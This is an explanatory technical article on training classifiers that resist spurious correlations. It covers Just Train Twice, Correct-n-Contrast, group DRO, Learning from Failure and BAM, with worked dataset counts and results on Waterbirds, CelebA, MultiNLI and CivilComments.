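# Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast: Training Classifiers to Resist Spurious Correlations Without Full Group Labels

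## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) can learn such a pattern instead of what it was designed to recognise. It may then have high average accuracy but fail on many of the examples where the pattern breaks. Just Train Twice (JTT) and Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) are training procedures that aim to prevent this without labels showing which training examples break the pattern. Both use one model to identify examples that probably do, then use the result to train a second model. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced JTT in *Just Train Twice* (2021), and Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues introduced CnC in *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022).

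### Waterbirds and its four groups

The recurring benchmark in this literature is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

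The background is the *spurious attribute* here. It predicts the label, but a gull in a forest is still a waterbird. A *group* is all the examples with the same class label and the same value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the *majority groups*, where the correlation holds. The other two are the *minority groups*.

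| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

These counts come from *ExMap* (2024), a later paper that uses the benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues do not list all four training counts, but the training column matches the figures they give: a total of 4,795, 56 waterbirds on land and the 95% proportions. Published tables of these counts disagree. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) swaps the two bird names and the two background names, which makes landbirds the rare class. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) gives the correct training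 counts but lists 2,225 for each landbird group in the test set, so its test counts do not add up to 5,794.

A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. It looks like a good bird classifier if judged only by this average, but its 240 errors include every image in both minority groups, the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land.

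*Worst-group accuracy* is the measure that exposes it. For a classifier $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, it is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

$$\text{WGA}(\theta) = \min_{g} \; P\big(f_\theta(x) = y \mid g\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is its label, and $g$ runs over the groups. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

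### ERM and group DRO

Ordinary training pushes a model towards the background rule because of what it minimises. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. Sorting the sum by group makes the trouble visible. If $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $L_g$ the average loss inside it, the same objective reads

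$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

Landbirds on land account for 73% of the weight in the ERM objective and waterbirds on land for 1.2%. A rise in the average loss on landbirds on land increases the objective as much as a rise 62 times larger on waterbirds on land, so ERM tends to keep a cue that works for the large groups.

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) removes the group sizes from the objective and minimises the loss of the worst group:

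$$J_{\text{group DRO}}(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

In practice, Sagawa and colleagues keep one weight per group during training. Each step raises a group's weight according to its current loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the model in proportion to that group's weight. Groups with higher loss therefore have more influence on the parameters. The procedure requires a group label for every training example, but not at test time.

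The change of objective has to be combined with limits on how closely the model fits the training data. A large neural network can fit every training image, and the loss is then near zero in all four groups, which leaves either objective almost nothing to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to that point on Waterbirds, ERM reached 100% training accuracy in every group but only 60.0% test accuracy on the worst one. Group DRO reached 76.9%, and on CelebA, a dataset of faces, it did no better than ERM (41.1% for both). The larger gains came when they kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early. After a search over such settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO, while average accuracy was 97.0% for ERM and 93.5% for group DRO.

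Stopping training early makes ERM worse. An ERM model stopped after one pass through the data scored close to a classifier that uses only the background, with 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy.

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies a good deal depending on who trains it. Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 99.3% on landbirds on land, 96.3% on waterbirds on water, 73.3% on landbirds on water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters (training settings chosen by a person) and reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% with plain ERM. The same remedy looks much more impressive against a baseline of 60% than against one of 85.5%, so it matters which ERM run a paper compares its method with.

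Liu and colleagues treat group DRO as an upper bound on what a method without training group labels can achieve. It is a useful reference point but not a strict limit. LaBonte and colleagues later compared group DRO with their own method, which needs group labels only for tuning, and their method scored higher on Waterbirds (93.0% against 90.7%).

### MultiNLI

MultiNLI is a text dataset with a much weaker spurious cue. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*.

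The correlation comes from how the data was collected. Crowd workers were given a first sentence and wrote a second sentence for each of the three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers often used negation to write contradictions. A simple classifier given only the second sentence labeled about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always predicting the most common class.

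Three classes and two attribute values make six groups, with these training counts:

| Class | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

Of the MultiNLI training pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word, 76.1% are contradictions, but these pairs make up only 7% of the 206,175 in the training set. A rule like the background rule for Waterbirds would answer "contradiction" when it finds a negation word and otherwise guess the largest remaining group, entailment. It would be right on 78,534 pairs, or 38%, compared with 33% for always guessing entailment. So a model cannot do well on MultiNLI by looking for negation, whereas on Waterbirds the background alone gives 95% accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues similarly call this a mild correlation that does not dominate the data. *Change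 is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark study of 20 training methods, classifies MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, where one attribute value is much rarer than another, rather than as a case of spurious correlation.

Liu and colleagues report that ERM still leaves a gap on MultiNLI, with 82.4% accuracy on average and 67.9% on the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word. Entailed pairs with a negation word are even rarer, yet ERM gets 80.4% of them right. Its accuracy is lower, at 77.0%, on contradictions without a negation word, a group of more than 57,000 examples. Group size alone evidently does not determine which group has the lowest accuracy. Because negation is a weak cue, most of the model's mistakes must have other causes, which suggests that MultiNLI will be the harder test for any method that infers groups from those mistakes.

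The attribute is crude because its list of four words leaves out *not*, so some "no negation" sentences are actually negated. Idrissi and colleagues kept the short list so their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

### CelebA and CivilComments

CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and the task is to classify whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Blond men are the worst group for ERM, with 47.2% accuracy, compared with an average of 95.6% in Liu and colleagues' runs. Liu and colleagues class non-blond women as a minority group because they go against the correlation between women and blond hair, even though they are the largest group.

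The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. The spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity, and researchers use two versions of the dataset. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for data that shift between training and use, has eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Crossing each with toxic and non-toxic gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The coarse version records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight. Its four training groups are 148,186 non-toxic comments without an identity, 90,337 non-toxic with one, 12,731 toxic without and 17,784 toxic with. Worst-group scores from the two versions are not comparable, so LaBonte and colleagues leave the published JTT and CnC figures out of their table.

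### Which splits are balanced

Only Waterbirds has validation and test sets with a different mix of groups from its training set. In those two sets, half of the landbirds are on water and half of the waterbirds are on land, but the four groups are not equal in size because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the backgrounds because they composed the images themselves. In the other three datasets, the validation and test sets are roughly as skewed as the training set.

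This affects the averages that papers report. The background rule would get exactly half of the Waterbirds test images right, so a plain test average would expose its failure. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set, which raises the rule's average to 95%. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses the same weighting. Applying it to the four ERM group accuracies from Liu and colleagues reproduces their average of 97.3%, while the plain test average would be about 86%.

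The balance also makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. The validation set holds 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the whole training set. With the training proportions it would hold about 14, and worst-group accuracy measured on 14 images is very noisy. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier. Even with 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, the worst-group accuracy they report for ERM, 47.8%, has a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

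### What group labels cost, and who has them

Group DRO needs an attribute label on every training example in addition to the class label. To classify toxic comments, for example, someone has to read each comment and record every identity it mentions. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released the nearly two million comments behind CivilComments, but only 450,000 have identity annotations. Cost and privacy can both prevent annotation. Someone must also know which attribute to label, which is hard when the misleading cue has not yet been discovered.

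The two main benchmarks don't reflect this cost because their attribute labels are easy to obtain. Waterbirds' creators chose the backgrounds themselves, and a word search supplies the attribute for MultiNLI. Researchers already have the labels and withhold them from the method under test.

Yang and colleagues separate three settings according to where the spurious attribute is known. With labels on both the training and validation sets, group DRO can run as defined above. With labels on the validation set only, a method has to train without groups but can still choose its hyperparameters by worst-group validation accuracy. JTT and CnC depend on validation labels in this way. The labelled set can be large; on MultiNLI it has 82,462 pairs, 40% as many as the training set. Some methods in this setting also train on the validation labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness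 to Spurious Correlations* refits the final layer of a network on a group-balanced part of the validation data. On Waterbirds, this lets the method use minority examples that JTT never trains on.

Without group labels in either the training or validation data, worst-group accuracy cannot be computed, even for tuning. Methods that rely on groups must use classes instead, and the closest available criterion is worst-class accuracy. Yang and colleagues call this the hardest and most realistic of the settings.

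## Training the first model so that its errors reveal the spurious feature

JTT and CnC both begin by training a model used only to separate the training examples that follow the spurious correlation from those that break it. This model must learn the background and not much else, because one that recognised every bird or memorised every image could not separate the two groups.

### Why the easy feature comes first

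Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning from Failure* that a spurious correlation harmed a network's accuracy only when the spurious attribute was easier to learn than the intended one. They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had that digit's own colour. They then trained networks on these images to name either the colour or the digit, and tested them on images where the two were unrelated. Networks trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, while those trained to name the digit scored 50.34%, compared with 96.41% after training on data without the correlation. The same pattern appeared in photographs of objects with artificial image corruptions, where the correlation reduced accuracy at naming the object from 80.00% to 22.72% but barely changed accuracy at naming the corruption.

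When colour was the spurious attribute, the loss on the majority groups dropped quickly towards zero during training, while the loss on the minority groups first rose and began to fall only once the majority loss was close to zero. When the digit was the spurious attribute, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

A derivation in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) accounts for the initial rise. Take a two-class model that starts out undecided. Let $\beta_c$ be the strength of the core feature (the one that defines the label, such as the bird), $\beta_s$ the strength of the spurious one, and $\alpha$ the share of training examples on which the two agree. At the first moment of training, the model's margin in favour of the correct class changes at the rate

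$$\frac{\beta_c + (2\alpha-1)\beta_s}{2} \;\text{(majority)}, \qquad \frac{\beta_c - (2\alpha-1)\beta_s}{2} \;\text{(minority)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, as on Waterbirds, the minority rate is negative whenever $0.9\,\beta_s$ exceeds $\beta_c$. When the rate is negative, the model first does worse than random guessing on minority examples, then improves.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved a related result for a two-layer network. Early in training, the contributions of the core feature $v_c$ and the spurious feature $v_s$ to the network's output for class $c$ grow in proportion to

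$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

where $n_c$ is the size of the class, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of its examples with the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number of examples with that feature in the other class. For waterbirds and water, the counts are 1,113 for the class and 1,057 − 184 = 873 for the difference. The background therefore grows faster than the bird if its squared strength is more than 1.27 times as large. For landbirds and land, 1.07 times is enough.

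MultiNLI looks very different. If we compare contradiction with the other two classes combined, negation words appear in 11,158 contradictions and 3,513 other examples, a difference of 7,645, while the contradiction class has 68,656 examples. Negation would need about nine times the squared strength of whatever else marks a contradiction. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes idealised features and a small network, but it suggests that a first model on MultiNLI is much less likely to rely on the spurious attribute.

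The same theory covers a slightly later phase, when the noise in each feature matters too. If the spurious feature has much less noise relative to its strength than the core feature does, it almost entirely determines the network's output on majority examples. Their loss is then close to zero, so they provide little gradient for learning the core feature. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues tested this by training a small convolutional network on coloured digits. Through the second epoch (pass through the training data), the network's output on majority examples depended almost exclusively on colour.

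Researchers also see this preference for simple patterns, usually called *simplicity bias*, outside problems with spurious correlations. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews evidence that networks fit smooth, slowly varying functions before more complicated ones, and that image networks rely heavily on surface statistics.

Simplicity bias can help a first model reveal the spurious feature when that feature is much easier to learn than the core one, as colour and background seem to be, but this is not guaranteed on a new dataset. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on artificial data in which both features were functions of strings of +1s and −1s, so that they could set the difficulty of each. When they used "staircase" functions, which a network learns in steps from simple terms to complex ones, the network learned both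 features at the same time, so there was no period when it had learned only the spurious one. They show that methods such as JTT can fail completely in this situation, and they argue that staircase functions resemble real data more closely than the alternatives do.

### Stopping before the errors disappear

JTT's error set is the set of training examples that the first model $\hat f$ misclassifies:

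$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

An ERM model that fits every training image, like the one Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, still relies on the background to classify new images, but it makes no training errors that would reveal this. The error set $E$ is empty, so JTT has nothing to upweight and its second stage is just ERM again. CnC has the same problem if it uses the predicted classes. It needs pairs of examples with the same label and different predictions, and there are none when the model predicts every training label correctly.

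Stopping too early is also bad, because the errors then reflect whatever the network has not learned yet. Suppose it has only learned that landbirds are common and predicts "landbird" every time. Its error set would contain all 1,113 waterbirds, 95% of them on water, and none of the landbirds on water.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by varying the length of the first stage on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 epochs. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high when the first model had trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and it dropped on either side. These are the first-stage settings their search selected:

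| Dataset | Epochs | Learning rate | Weight decay | Optimizer | Approximate updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 0.00001 | 1 | SGD with momentum | 4,500 |
| CelebA | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | SGD with momentum | 1,270 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 0.00002 | none | plain SGD | 12,900 |

The last column follows from the dataset and batch sizes. The first model trains for sixty epochs on Waterbirds and one on CelebA, but Waterbirds is so small that an epoch is only 75 updates. Measured in updates, the first model trains about three and a half times as long on Waterbirds as on CelebA, and a third as long as on MultiNLI.

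Besides early stopping, the settings in that table limit how closely JTT's first model fits the training data through a low learning rate and strong *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that pulls them towards zero. A rule that works for thousands of images can withstand that pull much more easily than the adjustments needed to fit one unusual image. For plain ERM on Waterbirds, the same search chose a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. JTT's first model uses a learning rate 100 times smaller and a weight decay 10,000 times larger, so its 60-epoch setting would not carry over to a different learning rate.

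The optimizer also mattered for BERT, the pretrained language model used on MultiNLI. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) applies one learning rate to all parameters, whereas AdamW, the usual choice for BERT, adapts the step size for each parameter. Liu and colleagues chose the optimizer for each stage by hyperparameter search. SGD worked best for the first model and AdamW for the final one, while every other method they tried on MultiNLI did best with AdamW. They report this as a tuning result, not a prediction. A likely explanation is that SGD at such a small learning rate trains BERT slowly and so acts as another form of early stopping.

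### How CnC chooses its first model

On Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and colleagues relied more on weight decay than on early stopping. They trained the first model for the full 300 epochs with a weight decay of 1.0 on Waterbirds, and for 50 epochs with a weight decay of 0.1 on CelebA. They relied more on early stopping for the other two datasets, training with SGD for five epochs on coloured digits and two on CivilComments.

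They chose among an ordinary ERM model, a heavily regularised one and a briefly trained one by a simple rule, which was to take the model with the largest gap on the validation set:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average accuracy} - \text{worst-group accuracy}$$

Using the accuracies from the previous section, Liu and colleagues' tuned ERM model on Waterbirds has a test-set gap of 97.3 − 72.6 = 24.7 points. The ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one epoch has a gap of 93.8 − 6.7 = 87.1 points, so the rule would select it by a wide margin. A model that had learned nothing would have too low an average accuracy to be selected.

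The rule needs the spurious attribute of every validation example, so CnC uses group labels before its second stage begins. JTT uses them less directly, by choosing the stopping epoch that gives the *final* model the best worst-group validation accuracy. CnC's rule takes less compute, because it can reject a first model without training a second one. However, it can accept a model that has memorised the training set, because such a model may still have a wide gap on validation images even though its training predictions are useless as a group proxy. The rule works because most of the candidates are already regularised.

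Zhang and colleagues report that the chosen first models' predictions matched the spurious attribute for 94.7% of examples on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is hard to interpret alone, because a perfect bird classifier would match the background in 95.0% of the training images. The CelebA figure is better evidence, because a perfect hair-colour classifier would match gender in only 55% of the training images, so a model that matches gender 84% of the time must be detecting gender itself.

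### Learning from Failure: a loss that favours easy examples

Holding a model back only limits how much it learns about the core feature. Nam and colleagues tried to push it towards the spurious one by changing the loss. Their first model minimises *generalized cross-entropy* (GCE):

$$\text{GCE}(p_y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. As $q$ approaches zero, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. Differentiating both with respect to the parameters $\theta$ gives

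$$\frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\; \frac{\partial\, \text{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

so GCE multiplies each example's usual gradient by $p_y^{\,q}$, a number that is small when the model is badly wrong. Take $q = 0.5$ and two images, one that the model already gets right with $p_y = 0.9$ and one that it gets wrong with $p_y = 0.01$. Under cross-entropy, the pull on the score of the correct class is $1 - p_y$, or 0.10 for the first image and 0.99 for the second. The hard image pulls ten times as hard, which is how ordinary training eventually gets round to the minority groups. GCE multiplies the two pulls by 0.95 and 0.10, which leaves both at about 0.1. Since easy examples vastly outnumber hard ones, the model stays with whatever rule fits the easy ones.

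The second model trains alongside the first. For every batch, the procedure updates the first model $f_B$ with GCE, then updates the second model $f_D$ with cross-entropy, weighting each example by

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

If $f_B$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 and $f_D$ gives it 0.5, the example's weight is 0.81. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is 0.09. This method needs no error set or stopping epoch for the first model, but the example weights keep changing as both models learn. Liu and colleagues consider these interleaved updates a source of instability, which JTT avoids by fixing its error set once.

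On digits with 99% colour correlation, accuracy on images with unrelated colours rose from 50.34% with ordinary training to 74.01%. At 99.5% correlation, it rose from 35.34% to 63.39%. The gain came from GCE. When Nam and colleagues trained the first model with cross-entropy instead, the second model scored 49.90% on the 99% dataset, no better than ordinary training. The cross-entropy model had already learned part of the digit task and got about half of the minority examples right, so its losses no longer distinguished them from the other examples. The GCE model's accuracy on the minority examples was close to random guessing.

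These gains did not carry over to every dataset. Zhang and colleagues ran Learning from Failure on a different coloured-digit dataset, with five classes and 99.5% correlation, and got a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%, the same as ERM. In Liu and colleagues' runs, it raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 30.0 points on CelebA and 5.4 on Waterbirds, but by only 2.3 on MultiNLI and 1.4 on CivilComments. Deliberate biasing helped so little on the two text datasets that tuning nearly removed it. Tuning selected $q = 0.5$ on both image datasets, but 0.1 on MultiNLI, the smallest value in the main search, and 0.00001 on CivilComments, which makes the loss nearly the same as cross-entropy.

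### BAM: a private correction for each example

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, introduced BAM, which keeps JTT's two stages but gives the first model an easy way to fit hard examples without learning from them. Each training example $i$ has its own trainable vector $b_i$, with one entry per class, which BAM adds to the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$ during the first stage:

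$$R_1(\theta, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

All the $b_i$ start at zero, and $\lambda$ controls how much they can affect the prediction. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary ERM. For an image that fits the background rule, the network soon predicts the right label, so $b_i$ grows little. For a waterbird on land, the loss stays high, so each update pushes $b_i$ further towards "waterbird". Soon $b_i$ is large enough to make the prediction correct, the loss on that image falls, and the network gets hardly any gradient from it. Because each $b_i$ belongs to a single image, fitting it doesn't help the model classify any other image.

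At the end of the stage, BAM discards the learned vectors and collects the examples that the network misclassifies without them. The training loss can therefore be close to zero while the error set still contains many examples. Li and colleagues plotted the vectors on Waterbirds and found, as expected, values near zero for most majority images and large values towards the correct class for minority images.

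This makes worst-group accuracy much less sensitive to the stopping time. On Waterbirds with $\lambda = 50$, first stages of 80, 100 and 120 epochs led to worst-group accuracies of 88.1%, 87.9% and 86.9%. With $\lambda = 70$, all three were between 88.4% and 88.7%. JTT's accuracy has already dropped when the first stage is this long.

In the second stage, BAM upweights the error set as JTT does, but continues training the same network instead of starting a new one. Li and colleagues compared the two options with identical error sets at eleven first-stage lengths from 10 to 120 epochs, and continued training won every time. They suggest that what the network learned in the first stage helps in the second. (BAM also has a stopping rule for the second stage that needs no group labels.)

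The table gives worst-group test accuracy. The ERM and Learning from Failure figures come from Liu and colleagues. Li and colleagues ran JTT and BAM themselves, with three random seeds each.

| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | JTT (re-run) | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 71.2% |

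BAM gains 16.6, 36.3 and 3.3 points over ERM, and 2.4, 4.8 and 3.1 points over the re-run JTT. Part of its lead over JTT may come from continuing to train the same network rather than from a better error set. On MultiNLI, BAM scores below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues originally reported for JTT. Li and colleagues also report 79.3% for BAM on CivilComments. The ERM figure is 21.9 points lower, but it comes from the version of the dataset with 16 groups, whereas Li and colleagues describe the attribute as identity or no identity, as in the coarse version. Their re-run of JTT scored 77.7%, so bias amplification and continued training together probably account for less than two points there.

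### A signal that survives full training

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that a fully trained network has similar loss on all its training examples, but that its predictions change more easily on some than on others. The case for stopping early assumes that there is no such difference. Kumar trained an ERM model on Waterbirds to convergence, blurred every training image and recorded whether the predicted class changed. It changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. A rule based on the background still works on a blurred image, whereas recognising a memorised image depends on fine detail that blurring destroys.

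Training a new model on data rebalanced with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. The method avoids choosing a stopping epoch but still requires choosing a blur size. Kumar tested only one blur size, on one dataset, with one random seed. Blurring also suits Waterbirds well, because a lake is still recognisable when blurred and a bird's beak is not. If the spurious attribute were a fine detail, blurring could have the opposite effect.

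## Just Train Twice: upweighting the examples the first model gets wrong

JTT uses the first model only to find the error set $E$. It then trains a new model on the same data, with the examples in $E$ repeated many times. Neither stage needs a special loss function or training group labels.

### The procedure

1. Train the first model on the training set with ERM and stop after $T$ epochs.
2. Run it on every training example and put the ones it misclassifies into $E$.
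3. Build a new training set with $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model on this larger set with ERM.

The last step minimises the upweighted loss

$$J_{\text{JTT}}(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, as before. Setting the upweight factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ to 1 gives ordinary ERM. Multiplying the losses directly would give the same objective without any copies, but an image with weight 100 in a batch of 64 would then count for more than the other 63 together. Copying spreads that weight over many batches.

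Liu and colleagues tuned $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the ordinary training settings together to maximize the final model's worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They chose an upweight factor of 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 6 on both text datasets. For text they tried only 4, 5 and 6, so a larger factor might have done better. The two models use the same learning rate and weight decay.

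In Liu and colleagues' released code, the sample commands for Waterbirds train the first model for 300 epochs and take its errors from epoch 60. One run can therefore supply error sets for several values of $T$, and only the second stage has to be repeated for each value.

### The Waterbirds error set, worked through

Liu and colleagues used the withheld group labels to examine the first model's error set. For waterbirds on land, ERM's worst group, *recall* (the fraction of the group that ends up in the error set) was 87.5%, and *precision* (the fraction of the error set that belongs to the group) was 19.1%. The paper also reports each group's *enrichment*, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set.

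These figures let us estimate the size and makeup of the error set. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land, and 87.5% of them, or 49, are in the error set. Those 49 images are 19.1% of the error set, so the whole set has about 257 images. Landbirds on water are 3.8% of the training set and have an enrichment of 6.97, so they make up 26.5% of the error set, or 68 images. The same calculation gives the other two groups. The last three columns below are calculated this way rather than published, and the counts could be off by an image or two.

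| Group | Training images | Share | Enrichment | In error set | After upweighting by 100 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 15.92 | 49 | 4,907 | 16.2% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.97 | 68 | 6,916 | 22.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 2.40 | 136 | 14,521 | 48.0% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.02 | 4 | 3,894 | 12.9% |
| Total | 4,795 | | | 257 | 30,238 | |

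The upweighted counts include 100 copies of each image in the error set and one of each image outside it. This gives 49 × 100 + 7 = 4,907 images of waterbirds on land.

The first model makes about as many errors as the pure background rule would (257 against 240), but many of them are on different images. The background rule misclassifies all 184 landbirds on water. The first model gets 116 of those right but misclassifies 136 waterbirds on water, which the background rule would classify correctly. The error set is therefore a poor way to identify minority examples, since only 117 of its 257 images come from the minority groups, just under half of all the minority images in the training set.

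It still does a great deal to the data. Before upweighting, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Afterwards, 75% of waterbirds are on water, and most landbirds (64%) are on water too. The useful comparison for a classifier is how much the background reveals about the bird:

| | Waterbirds among images with water | Waterbirds among images with land |
|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 85% | 2% |
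| After upweighting by 100 | 68% | 56% |

Upweighting has shrunk the difference from 84 percentage points to 12. The background rule would now get 61% of the upweighted images right, while answering "waterbird" every time would get 64%. A model trained on this set has to use the bird itself to do much better.

The larger set also makes training slower. With batches of 64, an epoch takes 473 updates instead of 75, so the second stage takes about six times as long as ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

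### The final model must not fit everything either

Changing the mix of training examples has little lasting effect on a model that eventually fits all of them perfectly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* for a broad class of methods that minimise a weighted sum of training losses. The class includes methods with fixed weights, such as JTT's second stage, and methods whose weights change during training, such as group DRO.

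The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\, x_i \left( f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i \right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Every step adds some combination of the inputs $x_i$, so the parameters can only move within the space that those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, there is exactly one point in that space where the model fits every label. The weights affect how the parameters get there, but training that reaches zero error always ends at that point. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

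They extended the result to very wide neural networks, and showed that a penalty on large weights helps only if it is strong enough to lower training accuracy substantially. The networks used on Waterbirds don't match the theorem's assumptions exactly, but experiments agree with it. JTT trains its final model on Waterbirds with the same low learning rate and strong weight decay as its first model. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM with those settings reached only 35.7% *training* accuracy on its worst group. A model constrained this strongly cannot fit every example, so the upweight factor affects which ones it fits.

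### Results on the four datasets

The table gives the worst-group test accuracy that Liu and colleagues report. They tuned every method by worst-group validation accuracy. CVaR DRO, explained below, is another method that needs no group labels for training. The last column, calculated from the others, is JTT's gain over ERM divided by group DRO's gain over ERM.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO | Share of gap closed |
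|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

On every dataset, JTT has the highest worst-group accuracy of the four methods that train without group labels. Its lead over Learning from Failure ranges from 2.4 points on MultiNLI to 10.5 points on CivilComments.

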